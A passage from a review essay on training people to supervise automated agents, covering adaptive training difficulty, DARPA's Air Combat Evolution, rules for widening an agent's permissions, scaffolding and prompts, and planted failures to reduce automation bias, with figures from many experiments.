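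Plott and colleagues then ran an experiment on a task much closer to an operator's. Trainees used pencil and paper to assign unmanned vehicles to several areas, each with its own goals and expected enemy activity. One group worked only on highly difficult scenarios, and another moved from simple to difficult ones on a fixed schedule. Two more groups had adaptive schedules, one starting at the easiest level and the other at the hardest. Trainees in these two groups moved up a level after a good plan and down a level after a poor one, or two levels if they had considered especially many or especially few of the relevant factors.

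The group with constant high difficulty did better than the fixed-schedule group on the second of the later tests, where the problems were less like those in training. It also finished training fastest. The adaptive groups took about 2.3 and 2.9 times as long, with no measurable benefit, and on the first test they considered fewer factors than the fixed-schedule group. Planning may be hard because it requires weighing many things at once, in which case simplified problems leave out what trainees need to learn.

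The same trainees later took part in an experiment on a digital version of the task. Those who received extra practice scenarios tailored to their errors did worse than people who had explored the system without them. They completed fewer tasks that the training hadn't covered and were less successful at rerouting vehicles. Plott and colleagues suspect that the extra practice focused people on single tasks at the expense of the whole system. Software that keeps steering trainees towards their weakest skill could have the same effect, although these trainees were already experienced, and easier practice tends to help novices more.

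Newer trials don't settle the matter. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) compared two simulators with 30 university students. One adjusted difficulty on a continuous scale after each performance, and the other kept it fixed. Students learned more with the adaptive simulator, but it also gave feedback immediately, while the other waited until after a quiz, so either difference could explain the result. In *Enhancing difficult airway management training* (2025), an adaptive version of a virtual-reality course for medical students did not clearly teach more than the ordinary version, but it took less time. This is the opposite of the result for the vehicle planners.

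Working with a robot guide dog is closer to the subject, because the user and the robot have to move together. *CANINE* (2026) tested ways of teaching this on simulated learners. An adaptive curriculum chose whichever sub-skill was expected to bring the most progress, while a uniform one rotated through them all. With 15 sub-skills, the uniform curriculum succeeded 90.2% of the time, nearly as often as the adaptive one, though the adaptive curriculum's advantage grew as the curriculum became more complex. Simulated learners improve in whatever way their programmers assume, so the small gap is weak evidence about people, but it suggests that a simple rotation is worth trying before building something more elaborate.

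Taking workload into account has better support. In *Neuroadaptive Training via fNIRS in Flight Simulators*, some novices advanced based on performance alone, and others based on performance plus workload, measured by a sensor that uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain. Trainees under the combined rule reached higher levels and performed better in a landing task and a situation-awareness task. In a third task, flying through rings, the performance-only group advanced faster at first but ended with worse performance and higher workload. They had apparently moved up while still straining. Heart rate and skin response are less direct measures of mental effort, so they may not work as well.

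Splitting up the task also makes it easier, but this approach has a worse record. In a companion analysis, Plott and colleagues report a loss of 29% when trainees practised separately what they would later have to do at the same time. Practising the whole task while shifting the emphasis between its parts gave a gain of 27%. The underwater-vehicle route looks more like whole-task practice, since every scenario involves both collecting and driving. A designer who adds agent errors should likewise have trainees watch for faults while they steer, even if the steering is easy at first.

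Trainees might also choose the difficulty level themselves. *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability?* (2025), a meta-analysis of simulation-based learning in higher education, found that computer control worked better for scaffolding, but that letting learners choose seemed better for moving from task to task. This choice may be riskier when the skill is spotting an agent's mistakes, because trainees who miss them have no reason to think they need more practice.

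### Air Combat Evolution

None of these trials made the agent's errors harder to spot or gave the agent more authority step by step. The best-known case of this is Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched in 2019 to have AI fly a fighter aircraft in close combat, or dogfighting. DARPA's *ACE* leaves strategy, targets and the choice of weapons to the pilot and gives the AI the details of manoeuvring.

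In DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), programme manager Dan Javorsek said the AI would begin with basic one-on-one manoeuvres, as new pilots do. Engagements would become harder and more realistic only after pilots were confident in the AI's "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". Testing would move from simulation to small aircraft and then to full-sized ones.

Confidence is a questionable condition for moving on to harder scenarios, since pilots can be more confident in an agent than its performance warrants. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) presents a better test for a pilot supervising a dogfighting agent, which compares the agent's actual chance of success, the pilot's estimate of that chance, and the pilot's own chance of success flying by hand. A pilot over-trusts the agent when they believe it is more likely to succeed than they are but it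 is actually less likely, and under-trusts it when they believe it is less likely to succeed but it is actually more likely.

Suppose a pilot would win 60% of engagements by hand. Against a new type of opponent, the agent wins 50%, but the pilot expects it to win 80%. This pilot is confident but trusts the agent too much, so harder scenarios should wait. Another pilot with the same skill expects an agent to win 65% of engagements when it really wins 90%. That estimate is too low, but it still leads to the right decision, to let the agent fly. Taylor observes that calibration must sometimes involve telling users to trust the system less. A programme that waits for confidence to grow doesn't allow for that.

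The AI advanced through the stages. In a simulated contest it beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. It then flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against simulated opponents, and DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulations. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but according to Edwards Air Force Base they never had to.

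It is harder to tell whether the pilots' trust was well founded. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials declined to give the AI's win–loss ratio on national security grounds, so outsiders can't compare the pilots' trust with the AI's record. The safety switch may have gone unused because the agent was reliable, or because the pilots trusted it too much and were lucky.

Research on pilots' trust has not yet made this comparison. Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, had nine pilots manage a mission during live flights while an agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. They measured workload and how often pilots disengaged the agent or checked on it, but left the question of whether the trust was appropriate to future work. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous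 Combat Aircraft*, tested a cockpit system that helped pilots divide their attention. With it, task performance and trust rose and workload fell. Air Combat Evolution partly funded the work. The agents only appeared to control the aircraft, however, and the gains came from the cockpit system rather than a sequence of training.

Javorsek himself came to think the Air Force was moving too fast. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), he contrasted it with carmakers, who had introduced driving aids one at a time over 20 years, with thousands of vehicles covering hundreds of millions of miles. The Air Force was trying to go from partial to full automation with one test aircraft and very few flight hours. Small steps give people more experience of the automation at each level, but a driver would be wrong to take years of good lane-keeping as proof that the car can handle a junction.

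More aircraft are now available, including a group of converted F-16s whose pilots can change between human and AI control with a switch (DARPA, 2026). DARPA acknowledged that hard questions remained about how trustworthy combat AI would be. That same month, Stassis (2026), in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, reported that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall saw simulations and exercises as the next step for building trust in semiautonomous aircraft. Kendall said, "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time."

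### Widening an agent's permissions

Office teams can extend an agent's authority in much smaller steps. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises teams to start an agent on one visible job, have a person review its work for the first few days, and give it more authority over a type of task after it has done that type well several times in a row. In a related lesson, Anthropic gives the general rule that an agent's autonomy should be proportional to its demonstrated reliability.

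Going task by task makes sense because agents such as OpenAI's perform unevenly. But a run of successes is weaker evidence than it seems. If "several" means five and each attempt is independent, an agent with a 25% success rate, like OpenAI's on serving code, has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so the rule would keep it out. An agent with a 79% success rate, like OpenAI's on monitoring, has a 31% chance, and one with a 99% success rate has a 95% chance.

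The rule also gives a mediocre agent many chances to pass. An agent that fails one time in five will produce a run of five successes after about ten attempts on average. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a team would need 59 successes in a row. Few teams will wait that long before letting an agent send routine emails, and they don't need to if mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. But 59 might be too few for an agent that deletes data or pays invoices.

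The count is also only as accurate as the reviewer. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its reviewer misses half the failures, it will appear to succeed 90% of the time, and its chance of passing on the first five attempts rises from 33% to 59%. Anthropic recommends giving the agent a rubric for what counts as passing on every task, which would help reviewers too. Reviewers also need practice with errors as subtle as the agent's real ones before the agent gains authority, because afterwards they will see fewer of its mistakes.

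## Prompts, hints and guided practice

Even when a course orders its scenarios carefully, trainees will meet errors they can't yet spot. The instructor can return to an easier scenario, or keep the same one and add scaffolding, such as pointing out the cloud in a satellite image or telling the trainee to open the review.

### Where scaffolding comes from

In *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) studied how a tutor helped 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from 21 interlocking blocks, a task too hard for them to do alone. The tutor let each child do as much as possible, tried verbal help first, and stepped in only when that wasn't enough. In their account, a tutor handles the parts of a task that are beyond the learner, so that the learner can concentrate on the rest. Tutors also win the learner's interest, simplify the task, keep the goal in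 view, point out important features, limit frustration and demonstrate solutions. Graded difficulty is a way to simplify the task, and prompts and hints mostly point out important features.

In the 2002 keynote address *The Why? What? When? and How? of Tutoring*, Wood describes a six-year-old girl who tutored well without being asked. She and a boy had to decide whether they had enough money for an 18-pence eraser. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one and concluded that they didn't. The girl picked up the coin, said it was ten, and slowly counted on from there to 18. The boy then did the count himself. The next day, working alone, he could do a range of similar tasks.

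Her help dealt with the one thing he had misunderstood, and she stopped as soon as he could carry on. *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction* (2010), a review of a decade of research, lists three marks of scaffolding: contingency (fitting the help to what the learner can currently do), fading (reducing the help over time) and the transfer of responsibility to the learner. Her help showed the first two. Wood thinks tutors find it very hard to hold back, because they have to move from doing the task to guiding it and finally to saying nothing.

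Scaffolding is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. Hendrick points out in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that the 1976 paper was descriptive and based on observations of a single tutor. Van de Pol, Volman and colleagues (2015) later ran a classroom experiment, reported in *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom*, and concluded that scaffolding was "not unequivocally effective". Its value depended partly on how long the students worked independently and how much effort they made.

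Trainees may come to depend on prompts and hints. Suppose an instructor speaks up each time the satellite system wrongly reports a cloudy image as empty. A trainee who opens the review only when prompted will catch all of these errors during the course and none afterwards. In the exercise log, this trainee looks the same as one who has learned to be careful about cloud. They may also learn to treat the instructor's silence as a sign that the system's verdict is right, just as operators make omission errors when they take the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong.

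### Telling trainees to use the agent

Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, tried scaffolding in a virtual-reality game about running a railway. New stations keep appearing, and the player has to connect them and assign trains before overcrowding shuts the network down. The player runs two separate networks at once and has to keep switching between them. A software agent carries out spoken requests and can do anything the player can do by hand, such as creating a line or moving a train.

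Eight volunteers took part in the first of two pilot studies, and all received the same instructions and tutorial. Four then had two practice sessions at their own pace and could use the agent or ignore it. The other four had guided practice. In their first session, an experimenter told them to request particular actions from the agent on a fixed schedule. In the second, they chose the actions themselves but had to give the next one to the agent every 30 seconds. Both groups then played four test sessions.

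All four guided trainees used the agent in the test sessions, making on average one request for every 12 actions they did by hand. Only one of the four self-paced trainees used it. However, the guided group did not deliver more passengers than the self-paced group. In the second study, five new volunteers had the guided practice and all of them then used the agent, but there was no self-paced group for comparison. The paper refers to "all eleven" people who received guided practice, although its two samples add up to nine.

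The samples are tiny. If guidance made no difference and the same five people in the first study would have used the agent anyway, random assignment would still have put four of them in the guided group about 7% of the time. The five out of five in the second study makes luck less likely. Wu and colleagues suggest that repeated requests had made using the agent almost automatic, so that it took little effort. This fits the surveillance game with the model cards, where people who hadn't practised with the agent were reluctant to try its automatic mode once points were at stake. But an experimenter had also spent two sessions telling the guided trainees to use the agent, so they may have concluded that they were supposed to.

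The unchanged scores aren't surprising, because the agent was doing only about 8% of the work, at one request for every 12 manual actions. Wu and colleagues also suggest that self-paced trainees may have learned more about designing a network while guided trainees were learning to work with the agent. They had warned that trainees might rely on the experimenter's prompts and never properly understand the task or the teamwork.

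The experimenter gave less help as the guided practice went on, at first deciding both what to delegate and when, and later only when. But the trainees never practised choosing when to delegate, which is the part of the decision that matters most for reliance. The main measure of teamwork, the ratio of requests to manual actions, didn't assess this timing either, because it counted a pointless request the same as a well-timed one.

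Suppose a ten-minute session has 20 prompts, one every 30 seconds. At five of them, both networks are close to overcrowding, and handing over an action saves the player eight seconds. At the other 15, speaking the request takes three seconds longer than doing the job by hand. A player who obeys every prompt loses five seconds overall, while one who asks only at the five busy moments saves 40. But the second player makes a quarter as many requests, so would look like a much worse teammate if judged by the number of requests.

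Some of the same researchers found signs that timing does matter. *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) again compared guided and self-paced practice, using an unfamiliar logistics task. Guided practice again led to much more teamwork with the agent, and this time the guided teams also tended to score higher. In a later analysis of the data, using the agent made the most difference during the highest-stakes periods of the game.

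That finding doesn't show that guided practice taught people to choose those periods. Players who were coping well may have chosen them because they had enough attention left to call on the agent when things got difficult. A better test would give two groups the same number of prompts, at regular intervals for one group and only when a crisis was building for the other, and then compare when each group used the agent without prompts.

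The railway agent is also easy to rely on. It does what the player asks and offers no advice, so a player can waste time on it but can't be misled by a wrong recommendation.

### A ladder of help

van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, gave help only when people needed it, and most of it came from the agent. Each of their 45 participants worked with a simulated robot to find earthquake victims and bring them to a command post. The robot's program could predict further earthquakes, which slowed down anyone who wasn't sheltering in a doorway, and it included the fact that jammed doors took two to remove. Participants started without this information. They did know that mud slowed walking and that severely wounded victims needed two carriers, which the robot's program initially left out.

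Participants therefore had to distinguish between the robot's actions, copying it when it went and stood in a doorway but not when it set off through mud.

The robot always began with a behavioural cue, such as standing in the doorway before an earthquake or moving back and forth in front of a jammed door. Twenty-two participants received only this cue, while the other 23 received more help if they didn't respond. The robot first sent them an explanation that it was taking shelter from an upcoming earthquake. The next message was an assignment to walk to the nearest doorway. If that failed too, headquarters sent a prompt to reflect, pointing out that the robot was standing still in the doorway and asking why. The messages stopped once the participant showed signs of having learned.

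After two training runs and a test run, participants answered questions about what they had learned.

| What participants noticed or understood | Cues and messages | Cues only |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that mud slowed the robot | 15 of 23 (65%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Expected the robot to cross mud at first | 13 of 21 (62%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Knew how to tell that an earthquake was coming | 18 of 23 (78%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
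| Knew where the robot would be before an earthquake | 23 of 23 (100%) | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| Knew where to take shelter themselves | 20 of 23 (87%) | 9 of 22 (41%) |

All of these differences except the second were statistically significant. The percentages here come from the paper's tables of counts because its text contains several errors. The text sometimes swaps the sizes of the two groups, and it gives 38% instead of 41% for the nine out of 22 people who knew where to shelter. It also reports that eight people recalled explaining to the robot why two carriers were needed and three recalled ordering it to help, but the table reverses these numbers. Recalculating the tests for the five questions from the counts reproduces the published results, so the errors don't affect the main findings.

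The messages clearly taught people when to follow the robot, partly because they gave away the answer. Someone who has read that the robot is sheltering from an earthquake only needs to remember it. It is less clear whether the messages taught people when not to follow. Nearly everyone in both groups chose their own route around the mud, but they had known about mud from the start. A better test is whether they realised that the robot didn't know about the mud, and the difference between the groups on that question could have been due to chance (p = 0.108).

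Without the messages, people often misread what they saw. Many in the cue-only group thought a robot sheltering in a doorway was doing nothing. Eleven mistook the shaking screen, which was the earthquake itself, for the warning. One participant saw the robot walk through mud and decided that robots were allowed to but humans weren't. But almost everyone learned what to do about the jammed doors, including the people who had only the cue. An instructor could save effort by running a few trainees through a scenario without prompts, then writing prompts only for the agent behaviour they misunderstood.

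People who received messages also rated their mental load higher, at 9.74 on a 20-point scale compared with 6.64 for the others. Van den Bosch and colleagues think this may reflect the work of learning, which might prove useful with longer training. It may also come from reading a chat window while doing something else. The cause matters in adaptive courses like the one with the underwater vehicles, because software that measures only the higher load might wrongly make the task easier.

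Better understanding did not increase trust. The two groups gave similar answers on every part of a questionnaire about working with the robot, including the part on trust, which averaged 3.4 out of 5 overall. Most participants filled in the questionnaire very quickly and rarely used the ends of the scales, so it could have missed a small difference between the groups.

Team performance hardly changed either. Earthquakes hit the prompted participants less often (8.5 times on average, compared with 11.1), the only significant difference in performance. They also walked through less mud, but that could have been chance. Every team rescued all the victims, so the number saved was no use for comparing them. In an earlier study with a similar task, participants also understood the robot better, but their teamwork and results were no better.

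The order of the steps is also questionable. Headquarters asked participants the question only if they had ignored a direct request to walk to a doorway, so anyone who complied never had to think about why. If the aim is for trainees to work out what an agent's behaviour means, it would make more sense to ask the question straight after the cue and give the instruction last. The experiment can't show which step helped participants learn, because the groups differed in whether they could receive any messages at all.

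### A required protocol at work

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), all Microsoft employees, tested the idea outside the simulator in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*. They ran an experiment during a training day for 388 staff of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had access to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The staff worked in 194 pairs, and each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half of the pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to discuss the plan on a video call and then ask Copilot to draft the document from a transcript of their conversation.

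The pairs with the protocol did much worse. Only 71 of the 97 produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 other pairs, and their documents averaged 10.68 points out of 22, compared with 15.63. If a missing document counts as zero, the averages fall to 7.8 and 15.0.

The protocol may not be the only reason the protocol pairs scored lower. The free pairs worked in the morning and the protocol pairs in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that ordinary afternoon tiredness is too small an effect to explain the gap in scores, but they can't rule out other differences between the sessions. An AI model graded the documents and tended to favour long ones, and the free pairs wrote 740 words on average, compared with 454 for the protocol pairs. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 4.96 points to 3.34.

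Many pairs also never carried out the protocol. Of the 62 with usable records, 23 couldn't meet online and 17 met but didn't use Copilot together. The 22 pairs that followed the instructions averaged 12.5 points, barely more than the 12.3 of those that couldn't meet, while free pairs with records averaged 17.2. Drafting together can't explain the low scores of pairs that never did it, so lost time, technical trouble and other differences that afternoon probably account for much of the gap.

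Farach and colleagues call the protocol behavioural scaffolding, but it didn't adjust to how a pair was doing, and it stayed in place during the test. The result therefore shows how people worked under the protocol, and is little evidence of what they might have learned from it. The protocol also set when participants should use the AI. Copilot had to write the first draft, though it didn't have the participants' knowledge of the company. Pairs weren't supposed to write the draft themselves and have Copilot criticise it, even if they thought that would be better.

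Later that day, everyone worked alone on a reply to common concerns about AI. Beforehand, the people from the protocol pairs had training that presented AI as a "thought partner" to exchange ideas with, while the others had ordinary lessons in using the software. The protocol group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the others 17.3, which was not a significant difference. Most documents received full marks, so there was little room for the groups' scores to differ.

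Of the documents handed in, 77% of the thought-partner group's were perfect, compared with 62% of the other group's. But only 87 of the 194 people in the thought-partner group handed one in, compared with 123 of 194 in the other group. Of everyone assigned to each kind of training, 35% of the thought-partner group and 39% of the other group produced a perfect document, so the apparent advantage disappears. The thought-partner group also became keener to explore and experiment with AI during the task. But they had started it with less favourable beliefs, probably because of the frustrating protocol, and Farach and colleagues think they were mostly recovering from that.

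### Prompts that leave the decision to the trainee

None of these experiments had trainees practise deciding whether an agent was the right choice at a particular moment. The question from headquarters came closest, since it made people think about the robot's behaviour before acting on it. The wording of a prompt determines how much of the decision is left to the trainee. In the satellite exercise, "Open the review" gives the action but not the reason. "Look at the cloud" gives the reason, and the trainee has to work out what to do. With "Would you accept this verdict?", the trainee has to work out both.

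An instructor could use the three in that order over a dozen cloudy images and give no help with the last few. The prompts should accompany the system's right verdicts as well as its wrong ones, or trainees will learn that a prompt means a mistake. If prompts appear on every cloudy image, trainees still have to look at the image to decide. Some clear images should have them too, so that the right answer is sometimes to accept the verdict without spending more time on it.

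An instructor can give more and more help on a single image while giving less over the whole course. A trainee who doesn't react to a question can get a hint and then an instruction, as participants in the rescue task did. On the next cloudy image, the instructor waits longer before saying anything. *Fundamental underpinnings of simulation education* describes a similar change in healthcare simulation. People learning to lead debriefings, the discussions held after an exercise, may first have a coach who interrupts them and later get comments only when they have finished.

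Software can also withdraw help. Reddig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of an algebra tutor: one showed every step of a problem, one removed steps as the student's estimated mastery rose, and one gave help on demand. Help on demand suits students who know they are stuck, but it suits operators less well, because an operator who accepts a false verdict doesn't feel stuck and so may not ask for help. Removing help as mastery rises is more promising, provided that the software estimates mastery from events without prompts. If it counts prompted successes, it will withdraw help from trainees who have learned only to follow instructions.

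Trainers may never need to remove some kinds of help. In *Permanent Scaffolding of Social Expertise*, Plutynski and Fang (2026) argue that experts in fields such as jazz and science continue to depend on the people who helped them learn. An operator's display could likewise include a permanent reminder that the system does badly in cloud, much like the summary card in the rerouting experiment. Depending on the reminder does no harm if it will always be there at work. But a reminder that appears only on images the software flags as doubtful is another automated aid, with its own rate of misses. Operators who check only those images will overlook every error the software fails to flag, so they need to practise with the reminder's mistakes as well as the agent's.

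## Letting the agent fail during training

Trainers plant failures because a good agent fails as rarely in a realistic simulator as it does at work. If an agent fails once in 100 tasks, a 50-task session has about a 60% chance of containing no failures (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). A trainee would need 299 tasks, or about six sessions, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

If trainers plant too many failures, trainees will overestimate how often the agent fails. Five failures in 50 tasks is a rate of 10%, ten times the real rate of 1%. Suppose checking a task takes a minute and always exposes a failure, while a failure that nobody catches wastes an hour. At the real rate, an operator who checks nothing loses an average of 30 minutes per 50 tasks, and one who checks everything spends 50 minutes. A trainee who believed the 10% figure would expect to lose 300 minutes by not checking, so they would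 check everything and lose an average of 20 more minutes per real session than if they had checked nothing.

Exaggerating the failure rate does no harm if the right decision stays the same. In this example, checking saves time once the agent fails more than once in 60 tasks. If an uncaught failure wasted ten hours, checking would save time at any rate above one failure in 600, so the operator should check everything even at the real rate. Exaggerated rates therefore matter more when an uncaught failure wastes little time. Trainers can limit the harm by telling trainees how often the agent really fails, or by ending the course with sessions in which it fails no more often than it does at work.

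### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested planted failures in a simulated spacecraft cabin. The cabin's life-support system controls oxygen, pressure and temperature automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve. An automated aid then raises an alarm, gives a diagnosis and lists the steps for handling the fault. To check the diagnosis, the operator clicks on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. The operator also has to record a reading every minute and respond to a signal that appears at random, so checking competes with other work.

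*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded from the analysis for not following instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use a diagnostic aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For one group, the aid then dealt correctly with all ten training faults. For the other group, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and an experimenter gave these trainees feedback every 20 minutes on how well they had detected faults.

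The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th, and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| Result in the test | Practised with missed alarms | Only told about failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks for information per minute with no alarm showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the 10th fault | 18.2% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the 13th fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |
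| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The percentages correspond to very few people. At the 10th fault, they represent two out of 11 with practice and eight out of ten without it, though that difference is still too large to put down to chance (p < 0.01). By the 13th fault the groups were almost level, apparently because the informed group had learned from one missed alarm during the test what the others had learned in training. At a real plant, an operator who has only heard a warning would have to learn this from a real fault.

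Practice with missed alarms did not protect against the wrong diagnosis. The comparison at the 14th fault is imperfect because everyone had worked through two missed alarms by then. But the groups had also checked diagnoses equally thoroughly during the first nine faults, when only one group had seen the aid fail.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory with the opposite pattern. Trainees who had been given wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that failures might occur. But they did not look at the displays more often when the aid showed no alarm.

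Trainees became warier of the function that had failed but kept trusting the one that hadn't. Bahner and colleagues regard this as a desirable kind of trust, which Lee and See described as functional specificity. It is the right response if the aid's diagnoses are reliable. If they aren't, the course also has to include wrong diagnoses, and Bahner and colleagues recommend covering the possible failures of every function. Ordinary practice is unlikely to cover them all by chance. If an agent fails once in 100 tasks, and half of its failures are missed alarms and half are wrong diagnoses, a 50-task session has only a 5% chance of including both.

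### The effect of a single failure

Planting one failure may be enough to change how people check. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students use a version of the aid that also carried out the repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. For half of them, the first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the experiment, add that all the students knew the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and had been told to cross-check every diagnosis.

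| Accepted the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In total, two of the 44 people who had experienced an earlier failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The published test gives p < 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p = 0.049, so the result is only just significant. Whether people had received five or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

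The early failure reduced trust sharply, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but people did not check less as their trust returned. Those who had experienced the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the other group, and the gap lasted for the whole two hours. From a trust questionnaire alone, the lesson would have appeared to be wearing off, though people's behaviour showed no sign of this. The extra checking took no measurable extra time, so being slightly too cautious did almost no harm in this task.

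*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a different reaction among drivers. Forty people rode in a simulated self-driving car on a motorway and could watch videos on a tablet. During the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell at once and later recovered fully, much as it had in Berlin, but drivers watched the road more only while the car was swerving.

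The kind of failure may explain the difference. Drivers can hardly miss a swerve, but a wrong diagnosis looks just like a right one until someone checks the readings. The Berlin students also had orders to check, whereas the drivers had permission to do something else. Trainers who want to build a lasting habit of checking should probably include failures that people can find only by checking.

Even a thorough check can miss a failure. Of the 11 people who accepted the final wrong diagnosis in Berlin, six had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other five had opened them all. When the experimenters then stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been, four of those five couldn't answer correctly. Three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the display had shown a much lower figure.

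Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". In another experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Those who caught the error had spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it had not. A log of clicks can therefore make a careless trainee look careful. Instructors can find out more by pausing the exercise and asking what the display had shown, as the experimenters did.

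### Whether practice with one failure helps with another

In an experiment published in 2016, 45 people spent three and a half hours learning to run a simulated plant with automatic fault repair. The automation never failed for one group, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for another, and sometimes failed to detect them for the rest. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure.

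People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept wrong diagnoses, as the Berlin results suggested. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did. The training had left the groups with different levels of trust in the automation, but those differences disappeared during the test.

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, also found wrong advice more damaging than no advice. In their process-control simulation, an aid worked perfectly for several trials, then either gave wrong advice or stopped advising. Accuracy fell in both cases, but much further after wrong advice. This comparison differs slightly from the Berlin one, because it is easier to notice that an aid has stopped than that it has silently missed a fault. Still, if a course has time for only a few planted failures, these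 results favour using wrong advice for most of them.

A study of drivers suggests that protection can sometimes extend to a new failure. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people drive the same simulated commute five times over 9 to 13 days. The car steered and controlled its speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. For some drivers, the car occasionally reached a situation it couldn't handle and signaled them to take over four seconds before the automation switched off. For the others, the car had no such limits. Both groups also faced a failure without warning, in which the display still showed the automation as active.

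Drivers who had experienced the announced limits kept monitoring better and intervened better when the car failed silently. Nkusi and colleagues had thought these drivers might become less watchful because they would expect a warning every time. The comparison is between two separate studies, so other differences between the drivers may have contributed. Nkusi and colleagues also found the responses to the silent failure alarming overall, even though a camera system warned drivers who looked away from the road for more than five seconds.

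One possible explanation for these results is that protection depends on what the operator has to do. An announced limit and a silent failure both require a driver to watch the road and take control. In the spacecraft cabin, operators catch a missed alarm by looking at the displays when nothing seems wrong, but they catch a wrong diagnosis by comparing it with particular readings after an alarm. Practising one of these checks doesn't exercise the other. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but designers can use it to group failures by the check that would expose them, then plant at least one failure for each check.

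### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking and judgement, and it leads to both omission and commission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that this bias affects beginners and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They made a narrower claim about complacency, which they said people could not overcome with "simple practice".

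Manzey also took part in the Berlin experiments, whose results seem to contradict this conclusion. Practice with missed alarms cut omission errors at the first miss from 80% to 18%, and one early wrong diagnosis cut later commission errors from 20% to 5%. The 2012 paper suggests that experiencing failures may be an effective countermeasure. The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, since in both experiments a few people who had already experienced a failure still made the error. But a hospital or power plant would want training that removed three quarters of such errors, and might not look for it after reading that training cannot prevent them.

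The conclusion holds better for instructions than for practice. Everyone in the missed-alarm experiment was told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it, yet most of those who received only these instructions still missed the first silent fault. An instruction can make people open the right display without making them take in what it shows, which also supports the review's argument that attention plays a central part.

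Better wording can make a warning more effective. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. Most people can do this well alone. An AI system advised them on 60 pictures but repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. They then judged 25 pictures without it.

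In an experiment with 175 students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than those who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same. A general warning about errors and bias also helped in a later experiment. But when Vicente and Matute added a group that worked without the AI, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than that group. This partial benefit is roughly what one would expect from the 2010 review.

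In the last 25 pictures, people kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was gone, especially if nobody had warned them. A planted failure that nobody corrects could likewise leave trainees believing that the wrong answer was right. The Berlin trainees who practised with missed alarms received feedback on the faults they had detected, so the feedback, as well as the failures, may have contributed to their better results.

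### Doctors with faulty advice

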